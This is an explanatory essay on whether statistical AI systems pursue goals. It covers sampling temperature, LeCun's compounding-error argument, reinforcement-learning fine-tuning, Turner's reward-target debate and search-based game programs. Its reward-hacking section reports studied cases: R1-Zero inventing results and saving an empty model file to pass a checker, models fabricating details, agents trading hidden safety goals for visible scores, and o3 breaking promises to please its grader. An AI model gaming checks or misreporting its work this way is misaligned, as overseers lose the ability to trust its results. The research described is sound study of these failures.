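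| Temperature | Chance of the better action | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Almost 100% | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 0.976 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.910 |
| Very high | 50% | 0.900 |

Randomness weakens the pursuit of a goal by degrees, depending on how high the temperature is relative to the differences in value between actions. At a temperature of 1, the policy looks close to a coin-flip, but swapping the values of the two actions would reverse which one is more likely to be chosen, so the policy still responds to what they are worth. The same temperature would hardly matter if the actions were worth 100 and 80.

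A softmax policy exactly maximises expected return plus the temperature *T* times the policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are. Designers often want to reward unpredictability during training, because a system that never tries the actions it rates lower can't discover that it has underrated them.

Language models use the same formula, but their scores are not estimates of return. The network scores every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. Lowering the temperature makes the text more predictable, but it makes the model better at a task only if training has given the useful continuations high scores.

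### Variation that remains at temperature zero

Temperature zero amounts to greedy decoding, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but often it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, as far as Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

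The differences begin with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When Thinking Machines repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical to the last bit. This is evidence against the common explanation that the processor's many parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add things up differently each time.

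The variation comes from other people's use of the service. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the server divides long sums among its cores, so the rounding changes slightly when the service is busier. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this change can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different text.

To remove the effect, the researchers rewrote the three operations in the network that add up many numbers (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with a better attention routine. The randomness that remains in a language model at temperature zero is thus a by-product of running the hardware fast, and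 an operator who can accept slower service can remove it.

### What sampling costs a chess network

Deliberate sampling has larger effects. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with search. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested the network's policy without search. They ran two tournaments among the full network, 15 versions of it cut off at earlier stages, and a separate reference network. The full network's Elo rating was 2268 when every player chose its top move, and 1367 when it and the cut-off versions sampled their moves at a temperature of 1.

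The 901-point gap between the two ratings doesn't measure how much sampling weakens play, because the ratings don't share a usable scale. Elo ratings come from results between players, so linking two tournaments requires a player who wins some games and loses some in both. The only player with a fixed rating here was the reference network, which stayed at 2292 and always played its top move. It won nearly every game against the sampling players, which shows that it was much stronger than they were but not by how much. Sandmann and colleagues call the absolute scale of the second tournament "meaningless".

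The published scores imply that sampling lowered the full network's rating by at least about 400 Elo points, and possibly far more. The reference network's score rounds to 100% over 32,000 games, so it dropped at most 160 game points. Even if it dropped all of them in its 2,000 games against the full network, it would still have scored 92% there, which corresponds to a gap of about 420 Elo points. When both networks played their top moves, they were only 24 Elo points apart.

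One chess position shows how sampling moves from the network's probabilities weakens its play. A knight sacrifice forces checkmate, and the network gives it a probability of 87.5%. The other 37 legal moves share the remaining 12.5%, and none has more than 1.4%. Each bad move is very unlikely, but together they cause the network to miss the win one time in eight. Halving the temperature would square all the probabilities before rescaling them, and the chance of a miss would fall below 0.1%.

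The sampling network still played effectively towards a goal. It won more than 90% of the available points against the cut-off versions, which also sampled their moves. When the researchers later entered their networks on the chess site Lichess, they sampled only the first five moves, to vary the openings, and used the top move from then on. This is a sensible use of chance when several openings are about equally good but a single later blunder can lose the game.

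### LeCun's argument that errors compound

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and at the time chief AI scientist at Meta, turned the danger of a single slip into a general argument against language models. They are *autoregressive*, which means that they produce one token at a time and add each to the input for the next. Let *e* be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

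P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 500-token answer is correct 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7% of the time. In the slides for his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) wrote that this problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* reported that he was still calling autoregressive LLMs doomed at a New York University seminar in September 2025.

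The algebra is right, so whether the argument holds depends on its assumptions. Miranda (2026) lists three in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in his Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

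Whether a system can recover from its errors makes the largest difference. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) argues that a model cannot undo an early error on its own, and proposes a mechanism for correcting text segment by segment. An ordinary language model can't delete a token it has already produced, but it can write "7 × 8 = 54, no, 56" and continue from the right number, much as a robot can't undo a wrong turn but can drive back. A commenter in the forum thread *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* thought this settled the matter, because "inner monologue works".

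Suppose a system makes an error on 1% of 500 steps but catches and undoes some share of its errors before they do damage:

| Share of errors caught and undone | Remaining error rate per step | Success over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 61% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 95% |

Success still declines exponentially with the number of steps. Repairing 99% of errors lets the system take a hundred times as many steps before its success rate falls to the same level, but the rate still drops to 0.7% at 50,000 steps. The table also assumes that the system notices its errors and can reverse them, which is reasonable for a line of code that fails a test but not for an email that an agent has already sent.

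The result changes more if the system can recover at any later point and only its final state matters. Let *ε* be the chance of going wrong from a correct state and *c* the chance of recovering from a wrong one. If *s* is the probability of being in a correct state now, the probability after the next step is (1 − *ε*)*s* + *c*(1 − *s*). Over many steps, this settles at *c*/(*c* + *ε*). With a 1% chance of error and a 10% chance of recovery per step, success levels off at 91% instead of falling to zero. *Faith and Fate* (2023), which LeCun's slide cites in support, gives the same fraction as an upper limit on long-run success, but applies it pessimistically to a model that recovers only by luck. The disagreement is therefore about how large *c* is, and a model that checks its work with a reliable tool should have a much larger *c* than one that doesn't.

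LeCun's definition of *e* obscures part of this disagreement. An answer that contains a slip and its correction can still belong to the set of correct answers, so *e* covers only the errors that the model will not repair. The formula is hard to dispute under this definition, but a 1% rate of visible slips is no reason to set *e* to 1%. The unrepaired errors have to be measured, and Miranda proposes doing so by comparing success at different lengths, with and without a checker such as Lean.

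### Replies about which errors matter

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that the error rate is constant. Using other groups' measurements, they argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context and that the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. Their formula has one error rate for these key tokens and another for the rest. If 45 of 500 tokens are key, each key token has a 1% error rate and the others have almost none, the chance of success is about 0.99⁴⁵, or 64%.

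But most of that improvement comes from assuming fewer errors. If the average error rate stayed at 1% per token, the key tokens would fail 11% of the time and the chance of success would be about 0.5%, slightly worse than in LeCun's version. The decay also stays exponential if key tokens are a fixed share of the text, because their number grows in proportion to the text. The slower decay in the paper requires *k* to grow more slowly than the text or stop growing, which Arbuzov and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. This seems plausible for an essay that develops one early decision, but less so for a long calculation in which every line matters.

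Errors that aren't independent can make a run more or less likely to succeed. If errors cluster in a few runs, more runs avoid them altogether. An average of five errors per 500-step run could mean that one run in ten contains 50 errors and the other nine contain none, so 90% of runs succeed at the same overall error rate of 1%. But an error that stays in the model's input may cause further errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches this intuition, without fitting it to data, using a failure rate that grows by a constant factor at each step. If the rate starts at 1% and grows by a hundredth of itself per step, it reaches 2.7% by step 100.

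There is experimental evidence that a model's errors can make its later errors more likely, with an important exception. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) raised the share of errors in a model's record of its own earlier steps, and the model's accuracy on later steps dropped sharply. Larger models had the same problem. "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did not. In the same controlled tests, GPT-5 with thinking carried out more than 2,100 steps, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, carried out 432. Under LeCun's formula, an even chance of getting through 2,100 steps requires an error rate of only about 0.03% per step. The language models that wrote long valid plans in the planning contest must also have left very few errors unrepaired.

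The formula can also support optimism. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of success falls to half after about 70 steps, and at 0.1% after about 700. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible, even though it raises the score on a test of single steps only from 99% to 99.9%.

### Using chance to recover from failure

Sampling can help correct errors. A method called *self-consistency* has a model answer the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points from this method on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. It works when the wrong answers differ from one another. If the model lacks a fact, it may give the same wrong answer every time, and voting won't help.

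If a checker can reliably recognise a good result, only one attempt needs to succeed. Suppose a program-writing model succeeds 30% of the time, its attempts are independent, and a set of tests recognises a working program. The chance that at least one of ten attempts works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%. A fully deterministic model that failed once would fail the same way on every retry with the same input. Variation between runs is therefore useful to someone who can check the results. But when every run has to succeed, even an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of completing ten independent tasks in a row.

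LeCun's formula also applies to systems that don't generate text. If a classical planner produces a correct 500-step plan and a robot has a 1% chance of failing at each step, the robot completes the plan 0.7% of the time unless it checks the results and corrects its errors. LeCun himself proposes a system that uses a learned world model to search for the sequence of actions that best meets a written objective. He wants the planning to allow for uncertain outcomes, for example by sampling several possible futures. This design is explicitly goal-directed, so even if compounding errors did doom language models, LeCun's conclusion would be the opposite of the claim that goal-directed AI has failed.

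## How training gives a statistical model an objective

LeCun's proposed system would use a written objective while it runs. An ordinary language model has no such objective in its program, but the training that set its weights had one. The later stages of that training shift the model's probabilities towards an outcome, and the model is still just as statistical.

### Predicting the next word

In the first stage, pretraining, the model takes in a passage and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The *cross-entropy loss* measures how badly it did:

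loss = −log *p*(the token that actually came next)

Suppose a passage begins "The parcel is on the" and continues with "desk". If the model gives "desk" a probability of 0.25, the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is 1.39. If it gives 0.5, the loss is 0.69. The training software calculates how each weight affects the loss and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, then repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

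This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If "desk" follows in 60% of such passages and "floor" in 40%, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an average loss of 0.67, while putting nearly all the probability on "desk" (0.99, with 0.01 for "floor") raises it to 1.85. The loss also doesn't reward the model for favouring good text over bad. If a third of the people who write about some topic repeat the same mistake, the best predictor gives that mistake a probability of one third.

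### The policy-gradient update

Reinforcement learning changes this procedure less than one might expect. In the description given by Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the language model is the policy. A program scores the finished answer, and the *policy-gradient* update then adjusts the weights:

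change in weights ∝ (return − baseline) × ∇ log π(answer)

Here π(answer) is the probability the model gives to the answer it has just written, and ∇ log π(answer) is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. The baseline is a typical return for the same question. Training makes an answer more likely if its return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

Pretraining uses the same ∇ log term, but it trains on text written by people and always makes that text more likely. Here the model writes the text, and the score determines how the update changes the text's probability. Every token in an answer gets the same multiplier, so a wasted step in a successful solution becomes more likely along with the useful ones. Over many samples this should mostly average out, provided that wasted steps are more common in failed solutions.

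### Learning from preferences

Most of the things people want from a chatbot have no scoring formula. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes how *reinforcement learning from human feedback* gets around this in stages. People first compare or rate answers. Their judgements are then used to train a second network, the *reward model*, which gives a number to any answer. Reinforcement learning uses those numbers as the reward.

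A common way to fit the reward model treats the gap between two scores as a prediction about people's choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A leads by 1 point, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. The resulting objective, learned from a limited number of comparisons, only approximates what people like.

### DeepSeek-R1 and checkable answers

For mathematics and programming, a program can check the result directly. The Chinese company DeepSeek documented an early large-scale case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To make the version called R1-Zero, it applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first showing the model any worked solutions. It rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

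For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The multiplier for each answer, called its *advantage*, was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and that their rewards differ only by correctness. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. A further rule limited how much one update could change the probabilities.

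After 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The solutions also became much longer, with more checking and changes of approach, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, so these patterns presumably became more common because solutions containing them were more often right.

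It is less clear how much of this behaviour was new. Clay and colleagues tried to teach models to produce a particular film quotation by rewarding only exact matches. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for some 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. Another that started at about 0.5% never did. But when near misses earned partial credit, reinforcement learning could teach behaviour that the original model had almost no chance of producing.

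R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added example solutions, a reward for keeping to one language, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 comparisons judged by another language model. It used the reward models' scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead R1 to exploit flaws in the scores.

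*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers now often use checkable rewards in fine-tuning. Clay and colleagues note that training over a long conversation could easily involve more than 10,000 actions, whereas earlier successes of reinforcement learning, such as board games, involved 250 to 3,000.

### A statistical model tilted towards reward

Training on reward alone can ruin a model's fluency or push it into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

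objective = average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over answers that the new model writes. It is zero if nothing has changed. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. This objective has an exact solution:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the full proof, which rearranges the objective into β log *Z* minus β times the divergence between the new model and the distribution in the formula. The first term is constant and a divergence can't be negative, so the objective is highest when the two distributions are the same.

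Suppose the original model has two possible answers. The first has a reward of 1 and a probability of 10%, and the second has a reward of 0 and a probability of 90%. At β = 1, the first answer's weight becomes 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27 and the second's stays at 0.9, so the first answer's new probability is 0.27/1.17 ≈ 23%. At β = 0.25, the first answer's weight is 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.46, and its new probability is 5.46/6.36 ≈ 86%.

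| β | Probability of the rewarded answer |
|---|---|
| Very large | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 0.1 | More than 99.9% |

If the original model gave every answer the same probability, this would be the softmax policy again, with β as the temperature. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence about which answers are good.

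After this training, the model is still a probability distribution over text, and software still samples from it. But the probability of an answer now depends both on how people write and on how well the answer serves an objective. This casts doubt on the premise that a statistical system produces likely output instead of pursuing a goal.

The formula describes the best possible result of training, which a real run may not reach. An answer with a prior probability of one in a million could in theory become dominant at a low enough β, but training can't reward it until the model writes it. The penalty can also be very weak. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, at which a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. If each round reached its optimum, the tilts would multiply, so two rounds at β = 1 would have the same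 effect as one at β = 0.5. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping training early.

### Sutton's claim that predicting words is no goal

In the September 2025 interview, Sutton argued that predicting text changes nothing in the world, and Patel conceded that next-token prediction is not a goal about the external world. Sutton also argued that without a goal, no reply is better than any other, so a model has no standard for judging its replies and nothing to learn from when a conversation takes an unexpected turn.

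His concession about Olympiad mathematics was narrow. He compared mathematics to standard planning, where the rules are known, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

Patel's longer reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), argues that "imitation learning is just short horizon RL", with episodes one token long. This is nearly right. Suppose a model samples one token and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the text. On average, the policy-gradient update points in the same direction as the cross-entropy update but is smaller by a factor of *p*, the probability the model gave to the correct token. If that probability is one in a thousand, learning would start a thousand times more slowly, because reinforcement learning gives no reward until the model samples the correct token, whereas pretraining supplies it.

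That difference strengthens Patel's other argument, that nobody could have trained a model from scratch to write whole applications by reward, and that the model needed imitation as a starting point. The film-quotation experiment shows the same dependence on imitation at a small scale. Patel also conceded that models don't keep learning on the job, that they need far more experience than animals do, and that people build the environments in which they train.

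Sutton's argument holds up well for a model that has only been pretrained, but two parts of it no longer apply after reinforcement learning. The reward makes some answers better than others, and for a mathematics problem the standard is the correct answer rather than what a person would have said. The model also affects what happens to it during training, because its own text determines its score. It doesn't matter that people chose the reward, since Sutton himself called the reward function "arbitrary" and gave winning at chess as an example.

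Sutton's complaint about learning still holds. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objected that once a language model is in use, "the weights never change". Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, mentioned partial exceptions, such as a code-completion model that its developer updates from many users' data at once. But a system can pursue a goal without learning anything, as the minimax player does when it plays to win without ever changing.

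### Three routes to goal-directed behaviour

A language model could come to act towards goals in at least three ways, which can also be combined.

1. **Imitating people who pursue goals.** Much of the training text records people trying to get something done. After a failed software test, the likeliest continuation is often another attempt at a fix, so a good predictor makes one too. It also copies the failures. If 40% of programmers in similar records gave up after the third attempt, an accurate imitator gives up 40% of the time.
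2. **Fine-tuning by reward.** If runs that continue past the third attempt pass the tests more often, the policy-gradient update makes giving up less likely. Persistence can then exceed anything in the original text.
3. **An outer loop.** Ordinary software can ask a model for several possible actions, have it predict the result of each, and carry out the one with the best predicted result. The model may be a pure predictor, but the whole system is an explicit goal-directed design, with its goal in the rule for choosing.

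On the first two routes, training shapes the behaviour, and what the behaviour aims at may differ from what the developers had in mind.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

In the policy-gradient formula, the reward multiplies the change in weights. It is not an input to the network, and after training it may not exist. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued from this that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce "reward optimizers", which he defined as agents that reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

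Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At the moment of reward, the robot's network is processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the training update strengthens those computations. Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The robot might later work out that the button causes the updates, but training has never reinforced decisions made for the sake of the button, so the robot has no evident reason to seize the button.

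Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't treat that as their main aim.

The argument is convincing against the idea that a trained system must want reward by definition, but it is weaker as a forecast. Turner limited it to certain policy-gradient methods and said he had not analysed training that starts from a language model. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the essay, notes that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

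### CoinRun

A system can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. The classic demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character dodges enemies to reach a coin. Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

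The agent paid some attention to the coin, missing it somewhat less often than an agent that ignored it would have. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, found that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, and suggested that the difference might come only from better avoidance of monsters and lava. An agent running right will often hit the coin by accident, so a success rate alone is weak evidence of what it is heading for.

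More varied training largely solved the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent then went for the coin wherever it was. In the original training levels, the agent could not distinguish "get the coin" from "get to the end". The equivalent ambiguity may be much harder to remove for a language model, because "do what the user wants" and "do what the grader will score highly" lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader is right.

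### Reward hacking

When the grader is wrong, reinforcement learning can raise a model's score without making it better at the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three families of models against learned reward models and estimated true quality with separate "gold" reward models. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward came without a matching gain in quality. Neither training reward model checked facts. One gave higher scores to confident details, and in 97% to 100% of tests, models trained on it made up details about things that don't exist. The other gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and models trained on it deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions.

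Checkable rewards are harder to exploit, but agents that can read files sometimes manage it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on office-like computing tasks in which shortcuts were available. One task was to build and evaluate a machine-learning model. R1-Zero read the checking script, which tested only whether certain numbers and a model file existed, then invented plausible numbers and saved an empty file. In its written reasoning, the model described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

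R1-Zero took such shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, the highest rate of the 13. DeepSeek-V3, which had the same pretraining but was then trained mostly on example answers, did so in 0.6%. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning encourages reward hacking, but the two models differed in all of their training after pretraining. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the comparison suggestive evidence about one model family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of zero, so a capable agent does not have to have a high rate. Thaman also reduced the rate by a relative 87.7% by closing off shortcuts, without lowering task success.

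*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that even without training on the task, leading models pursued the visible score at the expense of hidden safety objectives, and that reinforcement learning didn't correct this.

In a later essay, *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that such cases differ from what he had denied. He says that faking a test result is an unintended way to meet a specification, whereas a reward optimiser would aim for the reward number itself. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because a language model has already learned what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. A commenter on the essay suggested an intermediate position, that models such as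 OpenAI's o3 "want" to solve the task, where "the task" is closer to what gets rewarded than to what people intended.

Researchers can separate these possibilities by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this at Apollo Research and OpenAI with versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

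| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader. A fixed habit of finishing tasks would have produced similar rates in both columns, and a model that followed its developers would have broken the promise more often in the second. This experiment applies the blocked-corridor test to reward, and it is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can produce something more flexible than fixed habits. It doesn't settle the dispute with Turner, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it treats the grader's approval as an end or as a means. They also found the tendency in particular coding tasks, and a model might behave differently in ordinary conversation.

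## Systems that pair an explicit objective with learned networks

Even the developers may not know what objective a network has learned in training. One way to avoid this is to write the objective into the program, where anyone can read it, and to use learned networks only for judgements that nobody knows how to write down. Google DeepMind's game-playing programs, the best-known systems of this kind, are both explicitly goal-directed and statistical, although people who argue against goal-directed AI treat these as rival approaches.

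### AlphaGo Zero, one move at a time

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, at the board game Go. That version had started by imitating human experts. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its two parts, a neural network and a tree search.

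The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, along with a value between −1 and +1 that estimates whether the player to move will win. A program that simply played the most probable move would have a policy but no search.

The search explores moves and replies from the current position. Each *simulation* follows a path of moves until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the program averages the result into its record of every move on that path. At each step along the way, the program follows the move with the highest score:

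score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √(visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + *N*)

*Q* is the average value found so far after the move, *P* is the probability the network gave it, and *N* is how many simulations have already tried it. The constant *c* sets how much the program explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and 100 simulations have passed through a position with three possible moves:

| Move | *P* | *N* | *Q* | Exploration bonus | Score |
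|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.30 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The next simulation tries B, even though A has done better so far, because the program has tried B only 15 times and the network rated it fairly promising. If the simulation finds a strong reply for the opponent and returns −0.5, B's average drops to 0.06 and its score to 0.24, so the search goes back to A. If it returns +0.9, B's average rises to 0.15 and the search tries B again.

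AlphaGo Zero's objective was always to win, even though it chose some moves at random while it learned. During training, it ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. In serious games it played the move its search had visited most. In practice games it chose each of the first 30 moves at random, in proportion to visits, and it added noise to the network's probabilities so that the search would sometimes try moves the network rated as unlikely.

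AlphaGo Zero's written goal is the rule that scores a finished game. If someone reversed the rule so that the loser won, the search would immediately score finished games correctly, but the network would still evaluate unfinished positions by the old rule. The program would probably play for the wrong result until its search could reach the end of the game. Unlike the minimax player at noughts and crosses, AlphaGo Zero has part of its goal stored in a trained network.

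### How the search trains the network

The search usually recommends better moves than the network does alone, so its recommendations can serve as training data. If the search in the example stopped after 100 simulations, its visit counts would give A 80%, B 15% and C 5%. Training moves the network's 60%, 30% and 10% towards those figures. It also moves the network's value for the position towards the actual result of the game. The full loss is

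loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + a small penalty on large weights

where *z* is +1 or −1 for the result, *v* is the network's value, *π* is the share of visits to each move and *p* is the network's probability for it. The middle term is the same cross-entropy loss that language models minimise in pretraining, except that the network is predicting the choices of a search and not the words of a human writer. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search provides better targets for the network.

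AlphaGo Zero began with random weights. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on 4 of Google's specialised AI chips, while the earlier version used 48.

Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program, which was trained to win, was beating it within 24 hours.

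DeepMind then applied the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in a system called AlphaZero. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while the leading conventional program, Stockfish, examined 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 games of their 100-game match and drew the rest. Good learned judgement let it win while examining far fewer positions.

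### MuZero and the learned world model

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero needed the rules of the game to work out what position follows from each move. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), instead searches with a world model it has learned.

One network turns MuZero's input, such as a board or a video-game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third takes a hidden state and predicts good moves and the eventual return. The tree search works much as before, but it searches over hidden states, so MuZero never has to reconstruct the board or screen.

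These networks learn only to predict reward, return and the search's choices. A delivery robot built this way would have to learn that the lift is slow at lunchtime, because that affects its return, but it could ignore the colour of the carpet. The paper describes the agent as free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate. MuZero matched the superhuman strength of the earlier programs at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on a collection of Atari games, where programs that planned had previously done worse than programs that didn't. Its objective, the game's score, was still supplied from outside.

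### What the search adds

Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament without its search, so that it always played its most probable move. It earned an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program, with five seconds per move, earned 5,185. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, and a lead of 2,130 points, taken literally, means losing about one game in 200,000. Nobody could confirm that figure by playing, but it implies that the network alone would almost never beat the full program.

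Even without search, the later network was a very strong player. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 with a search running on 176 graphics processors, had a rating of 3,144 and would be expected to win only about 63% of its games against that network. Learning can evidently replace a great deal of calculation. But the network learned by copying the results of a search, so the 2,130-point gap between playing with and without search understates what search contributed.

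In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this further with "searchless chess", training a network with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's evaluations. The program evaluated every legal move and played the one with the best predicted chance of winning. By the definition used here, this is still an explicit goal-directed design, although it looks only one move ahead. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out how much the program's rating depends on its opponents. It reached 2895 in fast games against people on the chess site Lichess, but 2299 in a tournament among chess engines.

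The same paper describes the best searchless networks as playing at up to human master strength, and avoids the word "grandmaster" because the evidence doesn't support it. It starts with a network from the Leela project that learned to copy how often a search visited each move. The paper argues that this copying prepares a network poorly for playing without a search, so the network was trained further. Removing the search routine may not remove all planning, because researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside Leela's network.

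The strongest chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search. Those ratings come from yet another group of opponents, so the difference between them and 2895 means little.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) added search to two chess players, one trained by reinforcement learning and one that judged positions with a heuristic. Search made both stronger in every repetition. But with search, the learned player scored only 9% to 19% on average against the heuristic player, which also used search, and it managed at most an occasional draw against Stockfish. Search improves play, but a player that evaluates positions poorly remains weak even with search.

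### Why the recipe travelled slowly beyond games

Go suits this method because its rules define who has won, and a computer can apply them to thousands of positions a second without ever making a mistake about what a move does. Few other problems are like that. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* mentions logistics and chemical synthesis as areas where look-ahead search was already used in practice, and in both, people can describe the available steps fairly well.

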